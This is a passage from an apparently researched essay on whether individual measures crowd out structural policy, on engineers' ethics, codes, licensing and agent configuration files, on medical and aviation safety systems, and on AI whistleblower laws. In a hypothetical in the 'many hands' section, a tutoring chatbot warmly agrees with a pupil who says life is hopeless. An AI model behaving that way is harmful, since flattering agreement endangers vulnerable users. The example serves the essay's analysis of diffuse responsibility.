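*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments closer to the 2023 design. In the first, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students each rated the effectiveness of ten climate measures. Eight of the ten were individual measures for one group and structural measures for another, while a third group saw five of each. Afterwards, the three groups supported structural policies equally strongly and held the government equally responsible.

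The second experiment was better suited to revealing crowding out. About 625 members of the Australian public rated eight individual energy measures, rated eight structural ones, or took a science quiz. Support for structural policies again did not differ significantly among the groups.

A null result is weak evidence against an effect if the study was too small to detect it. By a rough calculation that assumes groups of equal size, the second experiment had more than an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups as large as the 2019 average. Each half of the first experiment had only slightly more than a 50% chance. The second experiment is therefore stronger evidence, though it doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

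Ghasemi and colleagues also asked how often people came across individual measures in daily life. Members of the Australian public who saw more of them were slightly less supportive of climate policy, as the crowding-out theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, they were also less inclined to think that individual action could replace structural change. Both findings are correlations, so they don't show whether seeing individual measures changed people's views.

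Anthropocene's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026) describes a larger study, by Ghasemi and other researchers, that used surveys of almost 2,800 Australians who each responded in at least two years between 2021 and 2024. People who recycled, cycled to work or ate a greener diet were more likely than others to support climate policy and to join in collective action. But when someone took up more of these habits in one year, their support for policy was neither higher nor lower the next. The habits and the political views probably both came from values that people already held.

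### Why the results differ

The 2019 experiments made people choose between a cheap policy and an expensive one. Ghasemi and colleagues asked people to rate some measures and then say how much they supported others, so participants could approve of all of them. Both situations occur in politics. People answering an opinion poll can support every policy on the list, but a government with time to pass only one bill has to choose.

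The later series by Hagmann and colleagues has a different weakness. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that people asked to invent measures after reading a list of individual ones may propose more of the same kind. This could explain the proposals without a deeper change of opinion, but it is less obvious why it would affect which charities people support.

Support for regulation also seems to depend on who pays. The Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior* summarises three surveys of almost 6,000 American adults in total. Reminding people of what they had already done for the climate made them feel that they had done enough, but did not make them less willing to act collectively. It had no effect on their support for a carbon tax paid by individuals, and it increased their support for one paid by companies. Because the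 respondents were American, these surveys also make it hard to attribute the conflicting findings to nationality, as Ghasemi and colleagues partly do when they suggest that Australians and Iranians may be less prone than Americans to see the two kinds of measure as competing.

The four-year study measured what people did, while the 2019 experiments measured how people reacted to news of an easy solution. A person can cycle to work for years without believing that cycling will solve climate change. The four-year study also compared answers given a year apart, so it would have missed an effect that lasted a few weeks, which might be long enough to matter during a parliamentary vote.

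Crowding out therefore seems to happen, but only under some conditions. It is most likely when people hear about a cheap measure as an alternative to a costly one, overestimate what the cheap one can do, and expect to pay for the costly one themselves. Even Anthropocene's account of the four-year study says governments can safely encourage small actions only if they don't present them as the whole solution.

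### Sunstein's objection

In *Conspiracy Theory*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2023) argues that no empirical evidence supports the idea that helping individuals makes structural reform less likely. He worked on more than 2,000 US regulations and never saw a measure aimed at individuals stop a structural one. He thinks surveys can't show that fuel-economy labels weaken support for fuel-economy standards in a real legislature, and he finds it more plausible that measures aimed at individuals alert policymakers to a problem and so build support for regulation.

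Chater and Loewenstein reply in *Where next for behavioral public policy?* that other senior policymakers have told them of cases where the promise of a nudge did weaken support for reform. Both sides are relying on recollections. Officials who think a label is enough may also never propose a standard, and Sunstein would not have seen those cases.

Sunstein also compares their account of corporate motives to a conspiracy theory. They reply that no conspiracy is necessary. Each company openly promotes its own interests, as ordinary economics would predict, and the message of personal responsibility happens to suit many of them.

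Other critics argue that individual action helps create demand for structural change. People often underestimate how willing others are to act, and visible action can correct that mistake. Their purchases can also show companies and politicians what they want. In England, a charge on plastic bags was followed by greater public support for other charges to reduce plastic waste. Chater and Loewenstein point out that the charge was itself a structural measure, so support spread from one such measure to another. They accept, however, that learning how personal actions add up can motivate people to support policy. But the four-year study is as much a problem for these critics as for Chater and Loewenstein, since new habits didn't increase political engagement either.

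Measures designed for individuals can still become law. In December 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring many new workplace pension plans to enrol employees automatically, after two decades of research on automatic enrolment as a way to help individual savers.

In their reply, Chater and Loewenstein agree that individual and structural measures should work together. They say the 2019 experiments were meant to show that crowding out can happen, not that it always does. They mainly worry that policymakers will "overbuy" individual measures in the hope of avoiding harder decisions. The evidence supports this fairly modest position better than the claim that individual measures generally undermine structural ones.

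### Blaming the users of chatbots

Technology companies were already shifting responsibility to users before chatbots became popular. Chater and Loewenstein give the example of online privacy, where companies promote consent buttons while opposing tighter regulation. Few people read the policies they agree to, and people who decline them usually can't use the service.

Critics such as Maitra and colleagues similarly argue that shifting responsibility for AI's harms onto users undermines democratic accountability. This argument is strongest when the user is vulnerable, as in the Raine case. The anti-litter advertisement blamed people for harming the landscape, but OpenAI's defence is that the person who died was responsible for protecting himself, at a time when he was probably least able to.

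However, any defendant accused of causing a death will point to other contributing factors, so OpenAI's legal defence is weak evidence of whether it wants to steer the public away from regulation. The company has also since introduced its teen default. It would be better evidence of deflection if a company advertised parental controls or AI education while lobbying against mandatory safety tests. Chater and Loewenstein found a similar combination in the packaging industry.

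No published experiment appears to have tested crowding out on AI policy, and the climate studies have mixed results. Parental controls and mandatory tests address the same problem, the controls cost voters nothing, and parents may overestimate how many families use them, all of which makes crowding out more likely. But AI companies would pay for the tests, at least at first, and the American surveys found no loss of support for a tax that companies pay. Support could still fall if companies persuaded people that testing would make chatbots more expensive or delay useful products.

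A fairly cheap survey experiment could test this. Researchers could ask one group whether chatbots should have to pass a safety test before release, and ask another the same question after describing parental controls. About 400 people in each group would give a good chance of detecting a fall in support from 60% to 50%. A third group could hear the same description and also learn what share of families use the controls, to see whether that information restores support for the test, as similar information did for the carbon tax.

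## How much harm can conscientious engineers prevent?

Teaching people about salt worked well where they added much of it themselves, as Chinese families do when they cook. Engineers seem to be in a similar position with AI. They choose the training data, write the tests and watch early versions fail, so careful engineers can act close to the cause of harm, before users encounter the system.

Engineers can also respond to hazards that rule-makers did not foresee. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) quotes an instruction given to the AI coding agent on one software project, a flight computer for glider pilots. The instruction says that the interface should avoid anything that encourages "continuous screen staring". A general law on AI is unlikely to contain such an instruction, but this one could matter a great deal to a pilot, who needs to look out of the window.

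Engineers also seem to have an advantage because one of them may be enough to stop a dangerous release, whereas a health leaflet has to persuade each woman separately. If ten engineers work on a model and each has a one-in-five chance of noticing a hazard and getting it fixed, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But this assumes their chances are independent, and interviews with engineers give several reasons to doubt that.

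### Does a code of ethics change decisions?

One easy way to encourage engineers to be more careful is to write down what careful engineers do. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and revised it in 2018. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affects what engineers say they would do.

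The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals, who needed at least five years' experience. Participants imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text.

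Everyone then read 11 short vignettes, each describing a dilemma. One was about whether to copy the company's code onto a personal drive to work at home. Most of the dilemmas came from questions that programmers had posted online. For each one, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, for either students or professionals. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code, 21 (43%) were willing to write test-cheating software, compared with 21 (38%) of the 56 who did not see it.

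This null result does not rule out a modest effect. If the ethics code swayed one professional in ten, the experiment would probably have missed it. By a rough calculation, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect on a given question only if the code changed the answers of about 27 in every 100 professionals, and correcting for testing 11 questions raises that threshold. Some questions also left little room for improvement. For example, nearly all the students declined to take the company's code home, with or without the ethics code.

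The comparison group had heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general appeal to ethics and can't show that such appeals are useless. It also recorded intentions rather than actions, and participants faced no deadline and answered to no manager. They couldn't choose a third option, such as asking a colleague, which many real engineers would probably try first. Real pressure might make a code matter less, or it might make it matter more if an engineer could cite it to a manager.

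Experiments in other fields have had mixed results. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) cites a meta-analysis that suggests why. The mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but codes had an effect when organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them.

Knowing about a real disaster may influence engineers' decisions more than reading a code of ethics. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the vignettes had been willing to write the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 had. McNamara and colleagues suggest that such stories could help engineers see the consequences of their decisions. That is plausible, though students who follow this kind of news may already have cared more about ethics.

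Engineers at Volkswagen understood the problem and objected to management, but they did not go to the authorities, and the cars went on sale. Researchers later estimated that the extra pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States alone.

### More awareness than authority

The broadest evidence on AI comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 studies of engineers, designers, managers and others in industry who work on the fairness, privacy, transparency or safety of AI. The studies were published between 2019 and August 2025.

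Work on AI fairness has improved considerably. In studies from before about 2022, many practitioners did not see fairness as relevant to their work, and testing for bias depended on a few volunteers who sometimes found problems by chance. Studies since 2023 describe specialist jobs and routine tests. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

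Laws seem to have shaped what practitioners worry about. In all four surveys that compared concerns, practitioners ranked privacy first, and privacy also has the best-known regulation. European practitioners were consistently more aware of these issues than others and often attributed their awareness to European law. Structural measures therefore help make engineers conscientious, so it is hard to separate the harm engineers prevent from the harm the law prevents.

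The main obstacle is lack of support from employers. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give this work lower priority than building and launching products. Teams are understaffed and often have to fit their checks into somebody else's launch schedule. The problem is worse at start-ups, which are often fighting to survive.

A similar number of studies report that practitioners lack the necessary expertise, so their well-intentioned efforts can go wrong. Some tried to remove bias by deleting the data on people's sex, although researchers have long known that this is inadequate. Others ran all the fairness measures in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

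Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, so it would be hard to dismiss their finding about weak company support as an outsider's prejudice. But the underlying evidence is thin. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. This literature can show what practitioners believe is stopping them, but not how much harm they prevent now or how much more they would prevent with better support. It may also undercount their successes, because a hazard that someone quietly fixes early in a project rarely leads to a scandal or a study.

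Most of the studies are also about older predictive systems, such as credit scoring. Deng and colleagues call for research on generative AI and for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace and stakes may create different problems.

Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, put some numbers on engineers' influence. They surveyed 217 people who work on software of all kinds, and 123 of them said that their employer's software raised ethical issues. Here is what that group reported:

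| Question | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Felt that their opinions on these issues were valued | 61% |
| Could rarely or never intervene | 25% |
| Rarely or never told senior colleagues their views | 19% |
| Said that telling them rarely or never affected the product | 27% |

These answers are more encouraging than the interviews. Most people who saw a problem spoke up, and most of them thought it made a difference at least some of the time. But they were judging their own influence. They also came from a paid online panel in which a third of respondents lived in Africa, so the percentages may not hold for AI companies in California. Of all respondents who answered the question, 38% said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. The survey had no question about whether they complied.

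### Who carries the risk of objecting?

Some companies employ people specifically to raise ethical problems. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people in and around the technology industry, most of them current or former ethics workers. The ethics workers' colleagues were usually friendly, but the ethics workers lacked the authority to require a change before a launch, so they had to persuade people one at a time. One ethics worker very rarely used the words "ethics" and "fairness" and offered instead to help teams "make a better product".

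Product managers controlled time and money, and companies judged product teams on launch dates and measures such as revenue or user numbers. An intern said he had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, and he never saw strong enough evidence. The company also reorganised its teams so often that he had three bosses in three months, which made it hard to learn what others had already tried.

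Objecting could also damage a career. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to be the one who discovered a problem just before a launch. He would then have had to act as a whistleblower, and he saw nothing that would protect him.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the sample could overrepresent frustrated workers or leave out those with most to fear. Either way, ethics workers seem to have been easy to overlook. Only one of the six product managers at large technology firms who answered a separate inquiry had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company.

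The interviewees thought that objecting was riskier for people from marginalised groups. Olson and colleagues, by contrast, found that women and Black respondents were more likely than men and white respondents to feel that their opinions were valued. The findings may differ because more than a quarter of the survey's respondents were Black women from the Global South, many of whom may not be in a minority where they work.

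Even engineers who feel secure may avoid raising some subjects. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) watched three company teams and a group of activists, 16 people in all, play a card game about what could go wrong with new technologies. In interviews afterwards, employees said that people at work accepted concerns about a particular feature, preferably ones with a technical fix. Someone who raised the effect of large language models on the climate found that colleagues wouldn't listen, because the company had told them to use those models.

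Who was in the room also mattered. One participant was willing to discuss the exploitation of workers among peers but not in front of managers. Another, who was not an engineer, tended to doubt her own judgement when an engineer with 20 years at the company disagreed with her. Yet the one team that played with its manager present said they could speak freely, so a manager's presence doesn't always stop people from speaking. Because they had so few participants, Widder and colleagues warn against applying their results directly elsewhere.

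Still, the interviews show that the 89% estimate is wrong to treat the ten engineers as independent. Engineers who share a manager, a deadline and a sense of which subjects are off limits tend to miss the same hazards and keep quiet about the same worries. In the extreme case, where all ten succeed or fail together, the chance of a fix is 20%, the same as for one engineer.

### The problem of many hands

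The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Dennis Thompson's "problem of many hands" to computing. Spreading work over many people makes blame hard to assign and harm harder to prevent.

Imagine an AI company builds a chatbot and a tutoring firm deploys it in schools. One team at the AI company removes explicit descriptions of self-harm from the training data. A second trains the model to produce replies that test users like, which tends to reward agreement. A third tests the model with single questions about suicide and gets sensible answers. The tutoring firm then instructs the chatbot to be encouraging and to keep pupils talking. The chatbot warmly agrees with a pupil who tells it over several weeks that life is hopeless.

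Every team did something defensible. The safety team didn't know that pupils would talk to the model for weeks, and the tutoring firm didn't know that its instruction would strengthen a habit the model had learned in training. Unlike the Volkswagen engineers, who recognised the hazard and failed to stop it, nobody on these teams recognised the hazard, so asking each engineer to be braver would have achieved very little.

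Firms do seem to divide knowledge in this way. Deng and colleagues report that engineers who build general-purpose models may have no access to data on how people use the products built on them, while those who build the products know little about how the models were made. A firm that wants to check its system for bias may find that another company holds the data it needs. But few of the studies they reviewed looked closely at such supply chains, so it is unclear how often these gaps in knowledge lead to serious harm.

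### Whom do engineers protect?

Engineers increasingly give part of their work to coding agents, AI systems that write and change software. They guide these agents with configuration files, which consist mostly of written instructions that an agent reads before or during a task. Researchers can use these files to see which ethical rules engineers write down as they work, rather than what they tell an interviewer.

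Gao and colleagues collected 40,079 such files from 8,893 public software projects. Two AI models searched them for statements matching Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and the researchers checked samples by hand. They found at least one in 39% of the files. Accountability appeared in 21%, transparency in 16%, privacy and security in 15%, and reliability and safety in 14%. Fairness appeared in 6%, and the wellbeing of people, society and the environment in less than 1%.

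Many of the rules are concrete and sensible. Some require the agent to ask a person before deleting anything, to keep passwords out of its output, or to say which checks it has not run. One file forbids a command that had destroyed people's work several times. Another limits each user's agents to submitting ten changes a day so that volunteer reviewers can keep up.

But the rules mostly protect people close to the work. In the 702 samples the researchers read closely, 57% mentioned engineers, maintainers or others in the project's community. Only 20% mentioned the software's users or society. The fairness rules dealt with translation, disabled users and people with less technical skill, but none of the 93 fairness files mentioned discrimination or bias.

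This is partly because the files exist to guide work inside a project. A rule can also help people it doesn't mention. For example, a rule that tells an agent to keep passwords secret protects every customer. The definition of an ethical statement was also broad enough to include much ordinary engineering practice. Even so, the pattern fits what Widder and fellow researcher Dawn Nafus call "dislocated accountability", in which engineers deal with problems in their own part of the system and regard downstream harm as someone else's job.

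One advantage of written rules over personal vigilance is that an engineer can write a rule once and spare every colleague from having to remember it, rather like setting a default. Whether agents obey these rules is untested. Engineers could enforce some of them with permission settings or scripts that block dangerous commands, but these kinds of files made up only 1.4% of the files with ethical content.

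The rules can also leave people with a lot of work. Among 95 files on accountability, 57 required a person's approval before the agent acted, while only 15 provided for a person to review its output. Approving a change in advance is quick but doesn't show whether the result is good.

### What makes medical norms bind?

Doctors also work in large organisations under pressure to save money, but their profession has much stronger norms about whose interests come first. Mittelstadt argues that medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

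| | Medicine | AI development in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and duties | A shared aim, the patient's health, and a legal duty to act in the patient's interest | No equivalent of the patient; companies and employees owe their main duties to shareholders |
| History | Centuries of argument about what makes a good doctor, with stricter rules after abuses such as Nazi experiments on prisoners | Short, general codes for people from many different disciplines |
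| Methods | Ethics committees, professional boards and past cases that help settle hard questions | Few proven methods, mostly tried in universities |
| Sanctions | Doctors can lose their licence, and patients can sue | A professional body can expel members, who can carry on working |

A doctor's conscience is therefore effective in large part because of how the profession is regulated. A doctor who refuses an improper order can reply that obeying could end their career, and the hospital can't hand the task to someone without a licence. An engineer who refuses to write cheating software can't say this, and the company can give the job to a colleague.

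Mittelstadt acknowledges that professional standards have not prevented all negligence by doctors, and he doesn't try to measure how much harm they do prevent. Some of what he found missing in AI development has appeared since 2019. The later studies describe specialist jobs, toolkits and review procedures, which are the beginnings of a method. But unlike medical boards, these belong to employers, who can cut them back.

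### Should engineers need a licence?

Mittelstadt suggests licensing the people who develop high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems such as police facial recognition. This licence would belong to a person, unlike a licence that a company must obtain before releasing a model.

Licensing might have helped at Volkswagen. An engineer who could lose the right to work has a stronger reason to refuse to break the rules, and so does any licensed replacement. But licensing would add little more than an exam to a code of ethics unless a regulator made the licence compulsory for that kind of work and took it away from people who broke the rules.

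Licensing would do much less for the pupil with the tutoring chatbot. Mittelstadt himself notes that people can rarely trace a fault in an AI system to one person or action, so a licensing board would struggle to decide whom to discipline. The law could instead require one licensed engineer to approve the complete system, much as engineers approve bridge designs. That engineer would need information from both firms, enough time to study it and the power to refuse approval, because otherwise the signature would mainly determine who gets blamed.

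A board would also have to agree on what a competent engineer does. It could reasonably test whether candidates know that deleting data on sex doesn't remove bias, but testing them on which definition of fairness is right would be much harder, because experts disagree. AI teams also draw on many disciplines and often span several countries, so it is difficult to say who needs a licence and who should issue it.

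Mittelstadt did not expect stronger professional accountability soon, since earlier proposals to license computing professionals had won little support. He also wanted attention to move from the ethics of professionals to the ethics of organisations, because a focus on unethical individuals distracts from harmful business models. Licensing alone would focus more attention on individuals. It makes most sense in narrow, dangerous fields where one person can understand the whole system and the company has its own legal duties.

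## What lets one person's care or objection take effect?

Volkswagen sold cars with the cheating software even though engineers there had objected to it. When Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), objected to the sleeping pill thalidomide in 1960, the pill never went on sale in the United States. In other countries, women who had taken it while pregnant gave birth to roughly 8,000 children with missing or malformed limbs, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

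Kelsey had worked at the agency for about a month when the application arrived. In an oral history published by the FDA, she recalled that her supervisors gave it to her because she was new and sleeping pills seemed easy. The manufacturer, Merrell, made glowing claims for the drug but supported them with about thirty doctors' reports, most of them closer to testimonials than studies. Kelsey asked for better evidence. Early in 1961 she read in a medical journal that some long-term users had developed nerve damage. She reasoned that if the drug could do that to an adult within months, it might also harm a fetus exposed to it for up to nine months. Merrell's research on its use in pregnancy covered only the late stages.

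Much of this depended on Kelsey's own judgement. Her earlier research on quinine and embryos had made her alert to the danger, and another reviewer might have accepted the warning label that Merrell offered. She also had to withstand pressure from Merrell, which wanted to sell the pill before Christmas, the best season for sedatives. Its representative complained to her boss that one of her letters was "somewhat libelous", but, as UChicago Medicine recounts, her boss backed her.

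But her doubts could stop the drug only because a 1938 law required companies to satisfy the FDA that a new drug was safe. Congress had passed the law after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed 107 people. Kelsey couldn't have proved thalidomide was dangerous, but she only had to find the evidence of safety incomplete, and she did so four times. She later called the work "really a team effort". The chemist and the pharmacologist who reviewed the application also found problems, and a serious fault in any one of the three reviews was enough to delay approval.

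The law also had two serious gaps. A drug was approved automatically if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, and the agency sent out a reminder on the 59th day in case a reviewer had forgotten. Companies could also give unapproved drugs to doctors for testing without telling the FDA who had them. Merrell supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, and told some of them not to bother much about keeping records. The FDA learned of this only after Merrell had withdrawn its application. It eventually identified 17 affected births in the United States, and traced 10 of them to these supplies. Kelsey's care could not protect those families, because the law gave her no control over supplies she didn't know about. Congress and the FDA closed both gaps in 1962 and 1963.

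The Cato Institute (2024) doubts that the FDA would have refused thalidomide permanently. It quotes two drug researchers who think even the 1962 law would not have kept it off the market, because the animal tests and small trials of the time could easily have missed the defect. That may well be right, since Kelsey herself said her objections were largely theoretical and the news from Europe surprised her. Still, she and the earlier law delayed the drug for fourteen months, long enough for doctors elsewhere to discover the harm.

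### Blaming people or changing their conditions

Kelsey noticed what others had missed, but organisations also need protection from the mistakes that careful people make. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes two ways of dealing with such mistakes in medicine. Under the "person approach", managers attribute an accident to somebody's forgetfulness or carelessness and respond with posters, retraining, extra procedures or discipline. Under the "system approach", they assume that even good staff will make mistakes and look for the reasons the defences failed. If a nurse confuses two drugs that come in similar bottles, for example, a hospital taking the system approach would change the bottles instead of disciplining the nurse.

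Reason prefers the system approach because the same circumstances tend to provoke the same mistakes in different people. He cites research in which about 90% of lapses in aircraft maintenance were judged blameless. He thinks the person approach survives partly because blaming someone is satisfying, and partly because it suits managers to separate an employee's mistake from anything the institution did.

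James Reason compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every alarm, procedure and skilled person has weaknesses, or holes, and harm usually occurs only when the holes in many slices line up. Some holes come from mistakes made at the time, and others from "latent conditions", such as understaffing or poor design, which managers and designers may have created years earlier. An organisation can look for latent conditions and correct them before anyone gets hurt.

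This picture can be too reassuring, like the estimate for ten independent engineers, because a single cause such as a rushed launch can weaken every defence at once. *Unsafe at any AUC* criticises the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failure is random. It also points out that accidents can happen when every part of a system works as intended, as in the tutoring chatbot example.

Experts can disagree about which kind of failure caused an accident. Reason wrote that the operators at Chernobyl broke the plant's procedures and switched off its safety systems. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, investigators found no departure from procedure, and the explosion resulted from unforeseen interactions between parts of the reactor. If so, stricter discipline in the control room would not have prevented it.

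The system approach still leaves a lot for individuals to do. Reason admired aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which have unusually few accidents for such dangerous work. Managers usually run them conventionally, but in an emergency the experts on the spot take control. These organisations treat people's ability to adapt as one of their main safeguards and train staff to expect failure.

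### Do surgical checklists save lives?

A checklist is a cheap way to change the conditions in which surgeons work. The team stops to confirm basic facts aloud, such as the patient's identity and the planned operation, rather than relying on memory. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) reported on eight hospitals in eight countries that introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). The death rate fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients to 0.8% of 3,955, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year.

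A much larger test followed in Ontario, Canada, which from July 2010 required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital adopted one. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications hardly changed. The results were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which effectively rules out a reduction by half.

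One possible explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without really doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist covered an editorial about the study by the patient safety expert Lucian Leape under the headline *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, staff completed it fully for only 39% of operations, and deaths fell only among the patients who got the full checklist. However, Urbach and colleagues suspect that much of that difference arose because the groups had different kinds of patients. For example, staff may skip checks in an emergency, when patients are already more likely to die.

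Lack of training is another possible explanation, since Ontario did not require hospitals to train their surgical teams together. But 97 of the 101 hospitals ran a special programme or course when they introduced the checklist, so any training that makes a difference must go further than that. The early study may also have exaggerated the benefit, because it had no comparison group and the staff knew that researchers were watching.

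A programme in South Carolina gave hospitals far more support. Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post surgical deaths* describes how the hospitals adapted the checklist to local conditions, tried it on a small scale, and observed and coached the teams using it. In the 14 hospitals that finished the programme, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by about a sixth, from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World*. These hospitals had volunteered and completed twelve demanding steps, so they may have been better than others at improving anyway.

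The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Ontario's range includes a fall of a sixth. A checklist probably saves some lives where managers give teams time to use it properly, but it is unlikely to halve deaths. An AI company that says its teams completed a safety review before every launch is reporting the same kind of figure as Ontario's 98%. That figure doesn't show whether anyone looked hard for problems or could have delayed a launch.

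### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Most mistakes in a cockpit harm nobody, and often the only people who know about them are the ones who made them. They have good reason to keep quiet if a report could cost them their licence. After a 1974 airline crash revealed how little information people in aviation were sharing, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, the US government set up a system to remove that fear. AOPA is a pilots' association. The system has run since 1976, and it works like this:

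1. A pilot, mechanic, air traffic controller or member of a cabin crew describes what happened and sends the report to the space agency NASA. It does not go to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them.
2. NASA checks for crimes and accidents. As FAA's *AC 00-46E* (2011) explains, it passes those reports to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. NASA removes anything that could identify the people in the remaining reports.
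4. Its analysts look for hazards and publish what they find. The FAA has promised not to seek the reports for use in enforcement.
5. The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way. It then waives the penalty if the person reported it to NASA within 10 days and meets certain other conditions.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS* lists several of those conditions for the waiver. The violation must not be deliberate or involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. Reason calls such an arrangement a "just culture", in which everyone knows which acts deserve blame. People who fear punishment for honest mistakes won't report them, but protecting reckless behaviour would be unfair and dangerous.

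The waiver encourages reports by making it in a pilot's interest to file them. Without it, a pilot who strayed into the wrong airspace would be confessing by filing a report, but the waiver makes reporting the mistake safer than hoping nobody noticed. AOPA says that pilots often file reports for this reason, so the system doesn't rely on unusual honesty. It is harder to say how many crashes the system has prevented. Even a rise in reports is ambiguous, because it could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that people have become more willing to report.

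Many airlines and other aviation employers now run similar schemes. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 programmes at 262 operators. An AI equivalent could let an engineer admit to skipping a test or misreading a result, and warn other companies against the same mistake. But anonymity would be harder to protect. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, while perhaps only five people know how an unreleased model did in a particular test, so removing the author's name may not hide who wrote the report.

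### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and had threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released most former employees from the promise.

A few weeks later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to give up such agreements, accept anonymous reports that would also reach regulators and independent experts, allow open criticism, and not punish people who go public when other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks from AI came from acts that were still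 legal.

Lawmakers have since met some of these demands. California passed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, and the European Union extended its general whistleblower directive to cover its AI Act. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill called the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| | Who is covered | What they can report | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of companies that train the most advanced models, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | January 2026 |
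| EU AI Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the Act | August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Breaches of federal law, or failure to deal with a serious danger to public safety, public health or national security | Introduced as a bill in May 2025 |

SB 53 bans retaliation against covered employees who report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and it bans contracts that prevent such reports. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update anyone who uses it on the status of their report.

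SB 53 covers a narrow set of dangers, however. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An engineer who believed a chatbot was encouraging distressed teenagers to harm themselves would probably not qualify for its protection, since the teenagers would be harmed one at a time. California's general whistleblower law might help, but only if the engineer had reason to think the company was breaking a law. SB 53's special protection also excludes an engineer who works on advertising and happens to see an alarming test result, because assessing catastrophic risks isn't part of that engineer's job.

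These laws protect the person who speaks up, but they don't stop the release. Kelsey could block a drug by finding its evidence incomplete. An engineer who writes to California's attorney general depends on the office to understand the problem, have the power to act and do so in time. An engineer who is fired for speaking up may have to spend years in court proving that this was the reason.

### What changed after staff spoke out?

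In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, opposing OpenAI's plan to remove its non-profit parent from control. The following month, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. The former employees may have influenced that decision, but many others had also criticized the plan, and OpenAI made the announcement after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the plan in court.

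Staff had less success in February 2026, when hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies not to let the US Department of Defense use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Within days OpenAI agreed to a contract with the department. After criticism from staff and the public, OpenAI tightened the wording on surveillance but kept the contract. The same month, the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned over the company's decision to test advertisements in ChatGPT and explained her reasons in the *New York Times*, but the tests went ahead.

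In the first case, officials outside the company had legal power over the decision. In the other two, executives could decide for themselves. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and objections that succeed quietly inside a company rarely make the news.

### Does resigning make things worse?

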